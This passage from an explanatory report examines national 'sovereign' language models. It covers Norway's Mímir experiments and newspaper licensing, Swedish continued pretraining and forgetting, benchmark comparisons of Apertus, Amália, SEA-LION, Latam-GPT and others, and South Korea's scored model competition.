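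The team trained nine more models to test particular kinds of text. For each, it took the base model trained from scratch and trained it for another 10,000 steps on a single subset, such as newspapers or fiction. The last four were versions of the core models that the team had also trained to follow instructions. All 17 models had 7 billion parameters, and together they took 270,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the specialised processors used for training).

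The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks, which they grouped into nine skills. The table ranks the core models on each skill, where 1 is the best.

| Skill | From scratch, base | From scratch, extended | From Mistral, base | From Mistral, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
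| World knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Norwegian language | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Summarisation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Translation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Variation and readability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The extra text improved every skill in the models trained from scratch. In the models built on Mistral, it improved four skills, made no difference to two and worsened three, including world knowledge. The library calls the gap between the two Mistral models very small and did not test whether it was statistically significant. Starting from Mistral improved world knowledge more than adding the extra text did.

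(The report contradicts itself on two rows. Its prose has the Mistral model with the base corpus leading on Norwegian language and the one with the extended corpus leading on fairness and truthfulness, as if someone had swapped the two columns.)

The effect may be small because Mistral had already learned from similar text. Its training data are unknown, so nobody can check. But researchers recently found books by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, a dataset that Meta used to train Llama, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI*. The books included 21 of the 47 novels in Margit Sandemo's popular series about the Ice People.

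### Newspapers helped and fiction hurt

The next table shows the change in average score relative to the base model trained from scratch. The first row is the extended model, and each of the others is a model that received one extra subset.

| Added text | Billions of words | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended corpus | 42.0 | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
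| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone gave almost all of the benefit. Adding 12 billion words of non-fiction raised the gain by only 0.15 percentage points, but the amount of training stayed the same, so each text was repeated fewer times.

Fiction was the only subset that lowered the average. The model trained on it produced the most varied text but had the worst grammar and punctuation. The researchers call this combination the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate known for very long sentences. The library concedes that it had no good way to test creative writing in Norwegian, and that its tests may favour commercially valuable tasks that are easy to automate.

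### What the comparison mixes together

The extended corpus is 42 billion words larger than the base corpus, but books and newspapers account for only about 26 billion of the added words. When the library added Norwegian text, it also increased the amount of foreign text to keep the languages in balance. The benefit of the extended corpus therefore can't be attributed to Norwegian publishing alone.

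Training on 160 billion words took a model through the base corpus about four times and the extended corpus about twice. Some of the extended model's lead might therefore come from less repetition, regardless of what kind of text was added.

The subset experiments avoid the problem with foreign text but have others. Each model was trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model it was compared with, and no model was trained for those extra steps on more of the base corpus. Some of the 6.37 per cent gain from newspapers could therefore be due to longer training. The fiction model got worse despite the extra steps, but it was trained on its small subset about five times over, while the newspaper model went through its own only two or three times. The library says it does not know whether the pattern would hold without this repetition.

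Newspapers probably help, since the effect appears in several combinations. The exact percentages are less reliable because each comes from a single training run.

### Language skill or culture?

Most of the nine skills involve handling language. A model can summarise an article, translate a sentence or tell an angry review from a happy one without knowing anything about Norway beyond its language. The world knowledge tests come closest to measuring culture, but the library's definition of world knowledge also covers scientific facts and geography in general. Commonsense reasoning covers everyday knowledge, only some of which is specific to Norway.

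The results also look more like a gain in language than in culture. Variation and readability is the only skill on which both models with the extended corpus beat both models without it under either version of the disputed rows. Fiction was the only subset that lowered the average, so adding books translated into Norwegian did not lower it, even though a translated American management handbook, for example, contains good Norwegian prose but very little about Norway.

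The researchers avoided a common weakness, the stilted wording of translated tests. The tests in NorEval, a Norwegian benchmark suite that grew out of related work, come from Norwegian sources rather than machine-translated English datasets, according to LTG Oslo's *NorEval dashboard*. But none of the nine skills tested shows whether a model's advice fits Norwegian values, or whether people who write with it sound less Norwegian. Mímir therefore addresses only the complaint about missing knowledge, and only in part.

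### Paying the newspapers

On 19 December 2025, the library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which manages copyright on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets an annual payment of 45 million kroner, adjusted for inflation. In return, the library may train language models on newspaper text once it is a year old. The agreement excludes magazines, the specialist press and all images.

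Publishers can withdraw their titles from future training. The library requires the remaining text to be representative in volume, language, genre and period, so it could end or renegotiate the agreement if too many publishers withdrew titles. Models it has already released would stay available. The library may not pass the corpus to outside companies, which have to make their own deals with the rights-holders. The agreement can therefore improve the library's models, but it does nothing directly for the foreign chatbots that Norwegians also use.

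Anyone may download the resulting models and use them commercially, but the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026) forbids using them to deliberately recreate their training text or to run a service whose main purpose is to replace the newspapers. Anyone who passes on a modified version must pass on these restrictions too. The library acknowledges that the licence is therefore not open source in the usual sense.

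Newspaper funding is in place for a second year, but in Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an article addressed to the culture minister, the heads of three rights-holders' organisations complain that the 2027 budget contains no money for the book agreement they have negotiated. They argue that books offer long arguments, specialist knowledge and a wider range of language than newspapers do. This is plausible, but Mímir offers little support for it, because non-fiction added little beyond what newspapers did. However, the models were small and the tests were not designed to reward long arguments, so the results don't refute the case for books.

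At NorwAI, the NTNU research centre that took part in Mímir, the copyrighted share of the Norwegian corpus has fallen substantially, while data from industrial partners have increased, according to *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026). In the Netherlands, the developers of GPT-NL trained their model on both a public corpus and material licensed specifically to them because, as they explain in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), it is hard to find enough text outside English while complying with copyright law.

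### What the licensed newspapers have done so far

The library's new Borealis models are built on Google's open-weight Gemma models. The most relevant Mímir result is therefore the small and mixed effect on the models built on Mistral, rather than the clear benefit for those trained from scratch.

The first Borealis models came out in May 2026 in two versions. The National Library of Norway (2026) fine-tuned both on the same examples, but added about 10,000 tasks derived from licensed newspapers to the training of one version. In these tasks, the model had to write a headline or an opening paragraph. This version did slightly better on some measures. The library expected larger differences only after proper pretraining on the licensed text.

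That followed in August, when the library launched the first models to use licensed newspapers in both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the documentation for one of these models, lists 35.9 billion words of training text, of which licensed newspapers supplied 3.5 billion, or about a tenth. Nearly four-fifths came from three public collections of web pages and PDFs. The annual payment comes to just over one øre (a hundredth of a krone) per licensed newspaper word.

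*Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compares Borealis 2 with the version of Gemma 4 it is built on. Both models answered 503 questions about the figures Norwegian law set on particular dates. Borealis 2 got 14 right and Gemma 23, a difference that could be due to chance. Borealis 2 gave outdated figures 25 times and Gemma 26 times.

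The extra Norwegian training did not help with this kind of fact, and neither model was useful for it. One reason may be that only 3.9 million words of the training text came from Lovdata, the legal database from which Nicolaysen drew the questions. Borealis 2 is also a preview, and Nicolaysen switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the newspapers because the library changed much else at the same time.

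### Gains and forgetting in Swedish

A Swedish experiment found a much larger gain in factual knowledge. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued pretraining Ministral 3, a newer family of small models from Mistral AI. They used 14.6 million articles (8.5 billion tokens) from Bonnier News, the publisher where Borggren works.

The main danger in continued pretraining is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it already had. This happens because training on the new text overwrites parameters those abilities depend on. A common precaution is to mix in some text similar to the model's original training data.

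The researchers wanted a model for Swedish newsrooms. They first tried eight training mixtures on a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on six newsroom tasks, such as writing headlines. Its average score fell from 39.7 to 37.0 when it trained on news alone, but rose to 41.5 when code, English and general Swedish text each made up a tenth of the mixture.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this mixture in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a much smaller set of added parameters, which limits how much the model can change. On the tests below, a score of 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

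| Test | Before | After, with LoRA | After, with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about Sweden | 20.6 | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| Newspaper quizzes | 60.1 | 71.4 | 68.9 |
| Recognising correct Swedish sentences | 51.7 | 59.9 | 39.6 |
| Sorting news by topic | 72.8 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1 | 53.3 | 30.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 43.7 | 36.8 | 17.7 |

The score for facts about Sweden doubled with either method. The quizzes are weaker evidence because they came from one of the publisher's own titles, so the model may have benefited from knowing the house style. The news may also not explain all of the improvement, because adding general Swedish text to any mixture raised the smaller model's quiz score. The researchers suspect that Swedish Wikipedia was responsible.

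How much the model's general performance fell depended heavily on the training method. On a general Swedish benchmark of seven tasks, the average fell only from 58.7 to 57.4 with LoRA, but to 45.9 with full fine-tuning. In the experiments with the smaller model, full fine-tuning moved the parameters more than twice as far from their starting point as LoRA did. Someone who looked only at the general benchmark would conclude that the training had failed, even though the model's knowledge of Sweden had improved greatly.

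To turn the adapted model back into an assistant, the researchers subtracted the weights of Mistral's original model from those of its assistant version and added the difference to the adapted model. This improved the LoRA model's headlines and summaries but lowered its score for facts about Sweden from 42.2 to 38.6.

Borggren and colleagues cite earlier work in which continued pretraining also improved models in Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic and Faroese. The Indian experiment described earlier shows a similar trade-off between languages, with a large gain in Kannada and a small loss in Hindi. The Portuguese results call for caution because Gervásio's lead over Llama disappeared once both models were instructed to assume a Portuguese context. Repeating the Swedish test with a similar instruction could show how much of the gain comes from new knowledge and how much from a greater tendency to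 assume a Swedish context.

### When there is little text to add

Sweden and Norway have a lot of text for small countries, but much less is available in their smaller languages. Borealis 2's corpus contained 24.3 billion words of Bokmål but only 1.1 billion of Nynorsk, the less common written form of Norwegian, so the library repeated the Nynorsk text ten times. Borggren and colleagues went through their corpus four times, a number that earlier research had found effective. Further repetition probably helps less and less.

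Northern Sámi, an endangered language spoken in Norway, Sweden and Finland, had just 42 million words before repetition. The agreement with the newspapers is meant to support Sámi models too, but the licensed papers contained only about 24,000 words of Northern Sámi. The state's websites also contain little of it. The National Library of Norway's *Freely available documents from Norwegian state institutions (Målfrid 2026)* lists 1.89 billion tokens of Bokmål from 720 official domains and 2.4 million of Northern Sámi.

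It would also be hard to tell whether a model had learned anything about Sámi life. NorEval has three tasks in Northern Sámi, two on translation and one on recognising grammatical sentences. A model could do well on all three without knowing anything about reindeer herding or joik, the traditional Sámi form of song.

Machine translation could supply more text, but it would have the drawbacks already seen in Tamil and other languages. If the library translated its Norwegian newspapers into Northern Sámi, a model trained on the translations might write the language more fluently, but it would mostly learn about the topics Norwegian journalists chose to cover.

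## How sovereign models compare with foreign ones

The cheapest way to get a sovereign model is usually to adapt a foreign one, as the National Library of Norway did with Borealis. Switzerland instead trained its own from scratch, and institutions across Latin America worked together on one model for the region.

### Routes to a sovereign model

The Swiss model, Apertus, came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers, at two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre, used up to 4,096 GPUs at once. According to the paper *Apertus*, about 40 per cent of the training text was in languages other than English. The developers used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if an older crawl had already collected the pages. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company that supports the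 project, reports that the supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and related research. That is about 37 times the amount used for all 17 of Norway's Mímir models.

Portugal built Amália more cheaply, by adapting an existing model. Amália is meant to write Portuguese as people do in Portugal rather than Brazil. The team started from EuroLLM-9B, an open model for European languages, and changed the last phase of its pretraining (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026, *AMALIA Technical Report*). The new mixture had roughly 107 billion tokens, of which 5.8 billion came from the Portuguese web archive. The team removed pages from addresses ending in ".br" to keep out Brazilian text. Pretraining and post-training together took about 26,000 GPU-hours.

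Singapore's SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asia. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the national programme AI Singapore built earlier versions by continuing to pretrain open-weight models on regional text. For version 4.5, released in May 2026, it used only post-training. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team trained a model from China's Alibaba to reproduce the output of a much larger Alibaba model, a technique called distillation. The training examples covered English and seven regional languages.

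The Chilean research centre CENIA coordinated the work of more than 60 institutions in 15 countries on Latam-GPT. They built it by further pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 on Spanish, Portuguese and some Indigenous-language text that they had permission to use. Members of a consortium can share the work and the cost, but they still have to choose between adapting an existing model and training a new one.

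| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Training text | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | None | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | Over 10 million GPU-hours, including related research |
| Amália | EuroLLM-9B | 9 billion | About 107 billion tokens | €5.5 million |
| SEA-LION v4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | Post-training examples only | Part of a S$70 million programme |
| Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | About 230 billion words | $550,000 |

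The costs are hard to compare because they cover different things. Amália's budget, given in INESC-ID's *AMALIA was officially launched and is now ready for open use*, supported a project with 80 researchers. Singapore's programme also pays for a second family of models, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). SpaceDaily's figure for Latam-GPT is so low that it probably leaves out much of the time participating institutions contributed.

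In Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, David Lam argues that training a model from scratch gives a country the most sovereignty. If a foreign developer changed the terms for its models, a country with its own would not be affected. Malaysia is the only country in Southeast Asia to have done this, with a model called ILMU. For the others, a change in terms would mostly affect future versions, because a government that has downloaded an open-weight model can usually keep running it.

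Adapted models can also become starting points themselves. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on SEA-LION, and AI Singapore has made a version of SEA-LION from Apertus.

Even developers with plenty of national text may rely on foreign models for post-training. Simplício and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B to write many of Amália's Portuguese example answers, because they considered it the best open model for European Portuguese. Values can pass from one model to another through example answers, so Amália might use European Portuguese words such as "comboio" (train) and still give family advice similar to Gemma's. The published tests of Amália do not check whether it does.

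### Ten models on six countries

Chae and colleagues tested whether national models do better on questions about their own countries. They gave ten models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per country, taken from naturalisation tests, school exams, civil service exams and online quizzes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the countries. The first four models are large, and the other six have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

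| Model | Developer's country | France | China | Korea | Thailand | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.1 |
| Mistral-123B | France | 95.2 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 90.5 | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperClovaX | South Korea | 90.5 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama3-8B | United States | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
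| Ministral-8B | France | 86.7 | 55.1 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 89.5 | 85.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Exaone3-7.8B | South Korea | 69.5 | 53.2 | 44.8 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | Thailand | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | Sweden | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

On the sixth country, the United States, every model scored at least 83 per cent.

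Of the sovereign models, only China's Qwen2 beat GPT-4o on questions about its own country. GPT-4o scored 15.9 points higher than HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, on questions about Korea. It scored 26.9 points higher than Typhoon on Thailand, even though the Thai questions came from a test that Typhoon's developers had published.

Qwen2-72B's lead over GPT-4o is small: it answered 93 of the 109 questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 89. The lead could come from training aimed at tests of this kind rather than from cultural knowledge. The questions came from C-Eval, a public Chinese test that Alibaba uses to promote its models, and the small Qwen2 scored exactly as well as a Qwen2 ten times its size.

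### The same model before and after

Comparing Typhoon with GPT-4o mixes the effect of Thai training with the effect of size. Typhoon started as Llama3-8B, so comparing those two is much fairer. Typhoon scored 45.8 per cent on Thailand and Llama scored 47.1, a difference of about three questions out of 227. Nordic-Llama3 also started as Llama3-8B, and it scored 61.4 per cent on Norway to Llama's 62.4, a difference of one question. The extra training therefore made almost no difference to how many exam questions either model got right.

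It did lower the Nordic model's scores, from 47.1 to 22.5 per cent on Thailand and from 37.9 to 22.8 per cent on Korea. This looks like the forgetting that Borggren and colleagues found in Swedish, though Typhoon showed little of it.

Native speakers noticed a benefit that did not show up in the exam results. Chae and colleagues asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, answers to questions about etiquette, taboos and food, and continuations of passages from well-known novels. On both tasks, Llama scored 1.0 for fluency in Thai and Typhoon scored 3.0. For fit with Thai culture, however, Llama scored 3.5 and Typhoon 3.0. If Llama often replied in English, that would explain how it could get the lowest possible score for fluency but do so well on culture. The Nordic model did worse than Llama on both fluency and culture in Norwegian.

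The Korean models did better in these ratings than in the exams. Exaone scored 4.0 for the cultural fit of its answers to questions, the highest of the small models, while Llama scored 2.3. HyperClovaX scored lower than GPT-4o on the same measure (4.3 against 4.8) but higher on the cultural fit of its stories (4.7 against 4.3).

Only 15 raters covered the six languages, with two or three for each. The gap between 4.7 and 4.3 could come from one rater giving one extra point. Norway's results provide little evidence about Norwegian efforts, since the Nordic model is Swedish. The study also found that sovereign models' safety testing was often weak.

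All ten models are now out of date, and foreign models have kept improving on local questions. On the natively written questions that Chen and colleagues collected, GPT-5.2 scored 46.6 in Korean and 45.1 in Thai, while GPT-5.5 scored 62.4 and 58.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 70 in both languages. These are F-scores, which combine the share of all questions that a model gets right with its accuracy on the ones it attempts. Newer national models are also built on better base models than Llama3-8B, so the Seoul results are a poor guide to the current gap.

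### Latam-GPT and regional knowledge

CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights in June 2026 without any test results. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, a language-model researcher who blogs as vgaraujov compared Latam-GPT with the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B and with two newer, smaller models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, all in Spanish. The CHOCLO benchmark has almost 105,000 machine-generated questions on subjects such as food, wildlife and public figures in Latin America. The Trueque benchmark has 500 questions that people have reviewed.

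| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| General academic knowledge | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT scored highest on CHOCLO at every level of difficulty. The blog post attributes this to the regional text, on the grounds that a model cannot work out facts about a Chilean dish that it never saw in training. But neither Llama nor Gemma was trained on this text, and Llama still beat Gemma by 6.3 points. Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points, so about three-quarters of that lead probably existed before the regional training began. One likely reason is that Llama has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Gemma, and can therefore store more obscure facts.

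Latam-GPT's regional training seems to have added about two points on CHOCLO and 2.6 points (13 questions) on Trueque. The same project produced the model and both tests, which may have raised the model's scores. On general academic knowledge, Latam-GPT scored almost 16 points lower than Llama. Vgaraujov suspects catastrophic forgetting but cannot confirm it, because CENIA has not released the model as it was before post-training. The gap may instead come from better post-training at Meta.

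In a companion post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, the same researcher asks whether Latin America needs its own model. The regional text could stay useful for longer than the model, since developers can train later models on it or let any chatbot look things up in it. This is a good argument in Latin America's case, because its model started from a 2024 release and was already two years behind when it came out. A model that looks facts up would also avoid the forgetting, though it might not write in a more local style.

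### Amália and the Brazilian default

Sovereign models most clearly outperform foreign ones at choosing between two forms of a language. Simplício and colleagues tested Amália on 70 sentences, each with a gap that either a European or a Brazilian Portuguese word could fill. In one sentence, about going to the station to buy a ticket, Portuguese people would write "comboios" for trains and Brazilians "trem". In a second test, of 200 conversations, the researchers told each model to use European Portuguese, and another model scored how well it did so. For comparison, they also used multiple-choice questions from Portugal's national school exams.

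| Model | Chose the European word (%) | Wrote European Portuguese when told (0–100) | School exams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amália 9B | 67.1 | 95.9 | 68.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 58.6 | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.4 | 88.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 28.6 | 18.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6 | 27.8 | 66.7 |
| Gervásio 8B | 30.0 | 24.7 | 66.0 |

Amália improved on its starting model, EuroLLM, in all three columns. Gemma usually chose the Brazilian word but wrote European Portuguese quite well when told to, so much of its problem is its default behaviour. Qwen and Llama mostly failed even when instructed to use European Portuguese, a problem that users could not easily fix.

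The ranking is reversed on the exams. Qwen, which wrote the least European Portuguese, did best on exams covering a curriculum written for Portuguese pupils. Some subjects, such as mathematics and biology, have little to do with Portugal, so this does not prove that Qwen knows more about the country. But Qwen would probably still be more useful to a student revising for the exams, while Amália would probably be the better choice for writing to a Portuguese ministry.

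Gervásio, the other model adapted to European Portuguese, did slightly worse than Llama in every column. It also had almost no lead over Llama at this size in the tests by Branco and colleagues. Because Amália's developers ran their comparison themselves, an outside test of both national models at the same size would be useful.

### Poland, Southeast Asia and Nigeria

Polish models have improved on cultural knowledge but still trail the leading closed models. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (2025) introduced a test of 600 questions on history, geography, traditions, the arts, grammar and vocabulary, and found that small Polish models could match much larger multilingual ones. Bielik, a family of open Polish models with 11 billion parameters, scored 63.0 per cent on the test in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) and 71.8 per cent in *Bielik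 11B v3* (2026), which reports that the new version beat the other open models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, had scored 89.5 per cent in early 2025, almost 18 points more than Bielik scored a year later.

SEA-LION has done well on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages that its own team maintains. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that a version based on Gemma 3 came fourth of 55 models overall and first in Tamil and Filipino. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) reports that a version based on Qwen came first. Each company was praising a version built on its own model. Most of the tasks in SEA-HELM, such as translation and summarising, measure language skill more than cultural knowledge. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a new edition of the tests that covers culture more broadly.

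Regional training can also help models answer questions about images. According to *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026), a version of Gemma 3 adapted to Southeast Asia did better on average with images from the region than open models more than twice its size, though a larger general model still beat it for several countries.

Some of these results depend on AI models as markers, which may overrate cultural knowledge. In the Nigerian study *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), native experts scored eight models' answers to 59 questions, and an automated marker gave much higher scores for cultural knowledge than the experts did. Such a marker may reward confident but wrong details about a ceremony if it lacks the information to check them. In the experts' scoring, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about five times as high as the next best model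 for cultural knowledge. AfriqueQwen, a 14-billion-parameter model adapted for African languages, was in the middle group with GPT-4o mini and two far larger open-weight models.

### Who uses sovereign models

Apertus has the best record of use. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads in its first year, more than a hundred derivative versions and at least 70 deployments outside the project. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since one organisation can download a model many times and someone who tries it once counts as much as a regular user. The number of deployments is more informative, but it does not show how many people each one serves.

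The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate official documents on its own computers, so staff do not have to send private information to an outside company. Apertus suits the job because it handles Switzerland's four national languages well. But according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the translation software previously used an open-weight model from France's Mistral AI. So the privacy does not depend on having a Swiss model.

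According to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), the Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to prepare items for its daily newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. The Zurich agency Liip tested the model in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, but has not used it for clients. Liip found version 1.5 more useful than the first release but still worse than commercial models at sticking to its sources. An engineer at Artificialy, the company behind Ticino's translation software, estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

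Fewer figures are available for the other three models. More than 200 teams registered for a competition to build products with models such as SEA-LION, but Tan does not report how many of the products people now use. NOVA FCT (2025) reports that Portugal plans to use Amália in public services through its government website and in a platform for universities. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* describes Latam-GPT as infrastructure for governments, universities and companies to build on.

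Most of the developers do not expect the public to switch from ChatGPT. Paulo Dimas, who heads a Portuguese AI research consortium, told Lusa (2026) that it was "very important to repeat" that Amália was not a Portuguese ChatGPT. Not competing with ChatGPT is reasonable for a project with a few million euros, and a good translation service can be worthwhile without millions of users. But having fewer users limits what these models can do about the homogenisation of writing. If a student in Lisbon writes her essays with ChatGPT, Amália's better European Portuguese will not affect her essays unless someone builds the model into a tool she uses.

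## Why governments pay for sovereign models

Sovereign models seldom answer questions about their own countries better than the best foreign models do, and most have few users. Governments still pay for them, partly for reasons besides protecting culture and language. They may fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off, want an AI industry at home, or like the prestige of a national model.

Each aim would lead a government to spend differently. If it cared mainly about culture, it could buy national books and newspapers and use them to adapt a foreign open-weight model. If it feared losing access, it would want a capable model on its own machines, whoever had trained it. If it wanted to build a domestic industry, it would pay local companies to do the hard parts themselves, even where a free foreign component would do. Prestige is harder to recognise as a motive, but a government that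 wanted it would probably back whichever domestic model ranked highest internationally.

Governments' stated aims vary by region. Gordon (2026) writes in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that Europeans mostly want to keep personal data at home, that the Middle East and much of Asia want local industry, and that smaller economies fear being cut off. South Korea is the best place to check stated aims against decisions, because its science ministry published a definition of a domestic model, a scoring system and, after some pressure, the scores.

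### South Korea's tournament

The Korean government launched its project in June 2025. It wanted a model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to drop one roughly every six months until two remained.

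*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the government's total budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 processors and shared them among three of the teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly paying Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. This is the most clearly cultural spending in the project, although a company building an ordinary commercial product for Koreans would want the same material.

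Some of the public case for the project did concern national identity. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the Korean interest to an answer from GPT-4 about Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed, which conflicts with the South Korean government's position. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, gives the similar example of ChatGPT using the name "Sea of Japan" for what Seoul calls the East Sea.

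Most Koreans probably agree with their government about Dokdo, but these complaints concern the state's official positions. A model could give the government's preferred answer on both issues and still answer questions about Korean funerals poorly.

The government's wider plans give culture a modest place. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI strategy committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, describes AI as a means of economic growth and a better quality of life. Its overall goal is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Culture and defence are two of the plan's twelve fields.

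### What counts as homegrown

In January 2026 the ministry was due to drop one team but dropped two. NC AI had scored poorly on the benchmarks. Naver Cloud's score was high enough to go through, according to the trade newspaper Digital Today, but the ministry disqualified it for reusing parts of a foreign model.

Naver's model could handle pictures and sound as well as text because it had encoders, separate neural networks that turn an image or a recording into numbers the language model can process. Naver had taken these encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. The licence allowed this, but the ministry had defined a domestic model as one whose developers carry out every step from design to pretraining, and it did not accept fine-tuned foreign models. Teams could borrow an open-source design if they reset the weights and retrained the component on their own data, but Naver had kept Alibaba's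 weights.

Naver argued that the encoders were a minor part of the system and that it had its own. Kan and colleagues say the ministry was unclear about what teams could borrow and settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry disagrees. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung says in The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) that, as far as he knew, Naver had never asked about the encoders. The newspaper also reports the government's position that the guidelines included relevant examples.

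The rule behind this decision looks most like industrial policy. The ministry said it wanted to be able to develop and control its models in any situation, and a team that has trained every component is better placed to improve them all. That is mainly an argument about domestic skills. The ministry did not disqualify Naver on cultural grounds, although a Chinese image encoder might affect how well a model recognises a Korean dish in a photograph. Fear of losing access also explains the decision poorly, since Alibaba could not take back weights that Naver had already downloaded under an open licence. Norway's Borealis, Singapore's SEA-LION and Latam-GPT would all fail the same rule, while Switzerland's Apertus would probably pass.

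Naver soon regained the government's favour. In September its consortium beat one led by SK Telecom for a state project to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, 2026). By then the ministry had filled the empty place in the main competition with Motif Technologies, a start-up of fewer than 30 people.

### The August 2026 scores

The four remaining teams submitted new models for a second round worth 100 points. Benchmarks counted for 40 points. Of these, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international measure that combines tests of skills such as coding and scientific reasoning, and 15 from a test by Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA).

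Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points: 10 for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the wider benefits of each team's work. Users awarded the last 25, with up to 15 coming from 49 heads of AI start-ups and up to 10 from 185 members of the public.

The ministry at first withheld the individual scores. It released them on 27 August, after Motif objected to its elimination and the other teams agreed to publication. The table is based on Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

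| Team | Index, original score | Index (out of 25) | NIA test (15) | Experts (35) | Start-up heads (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47.4 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

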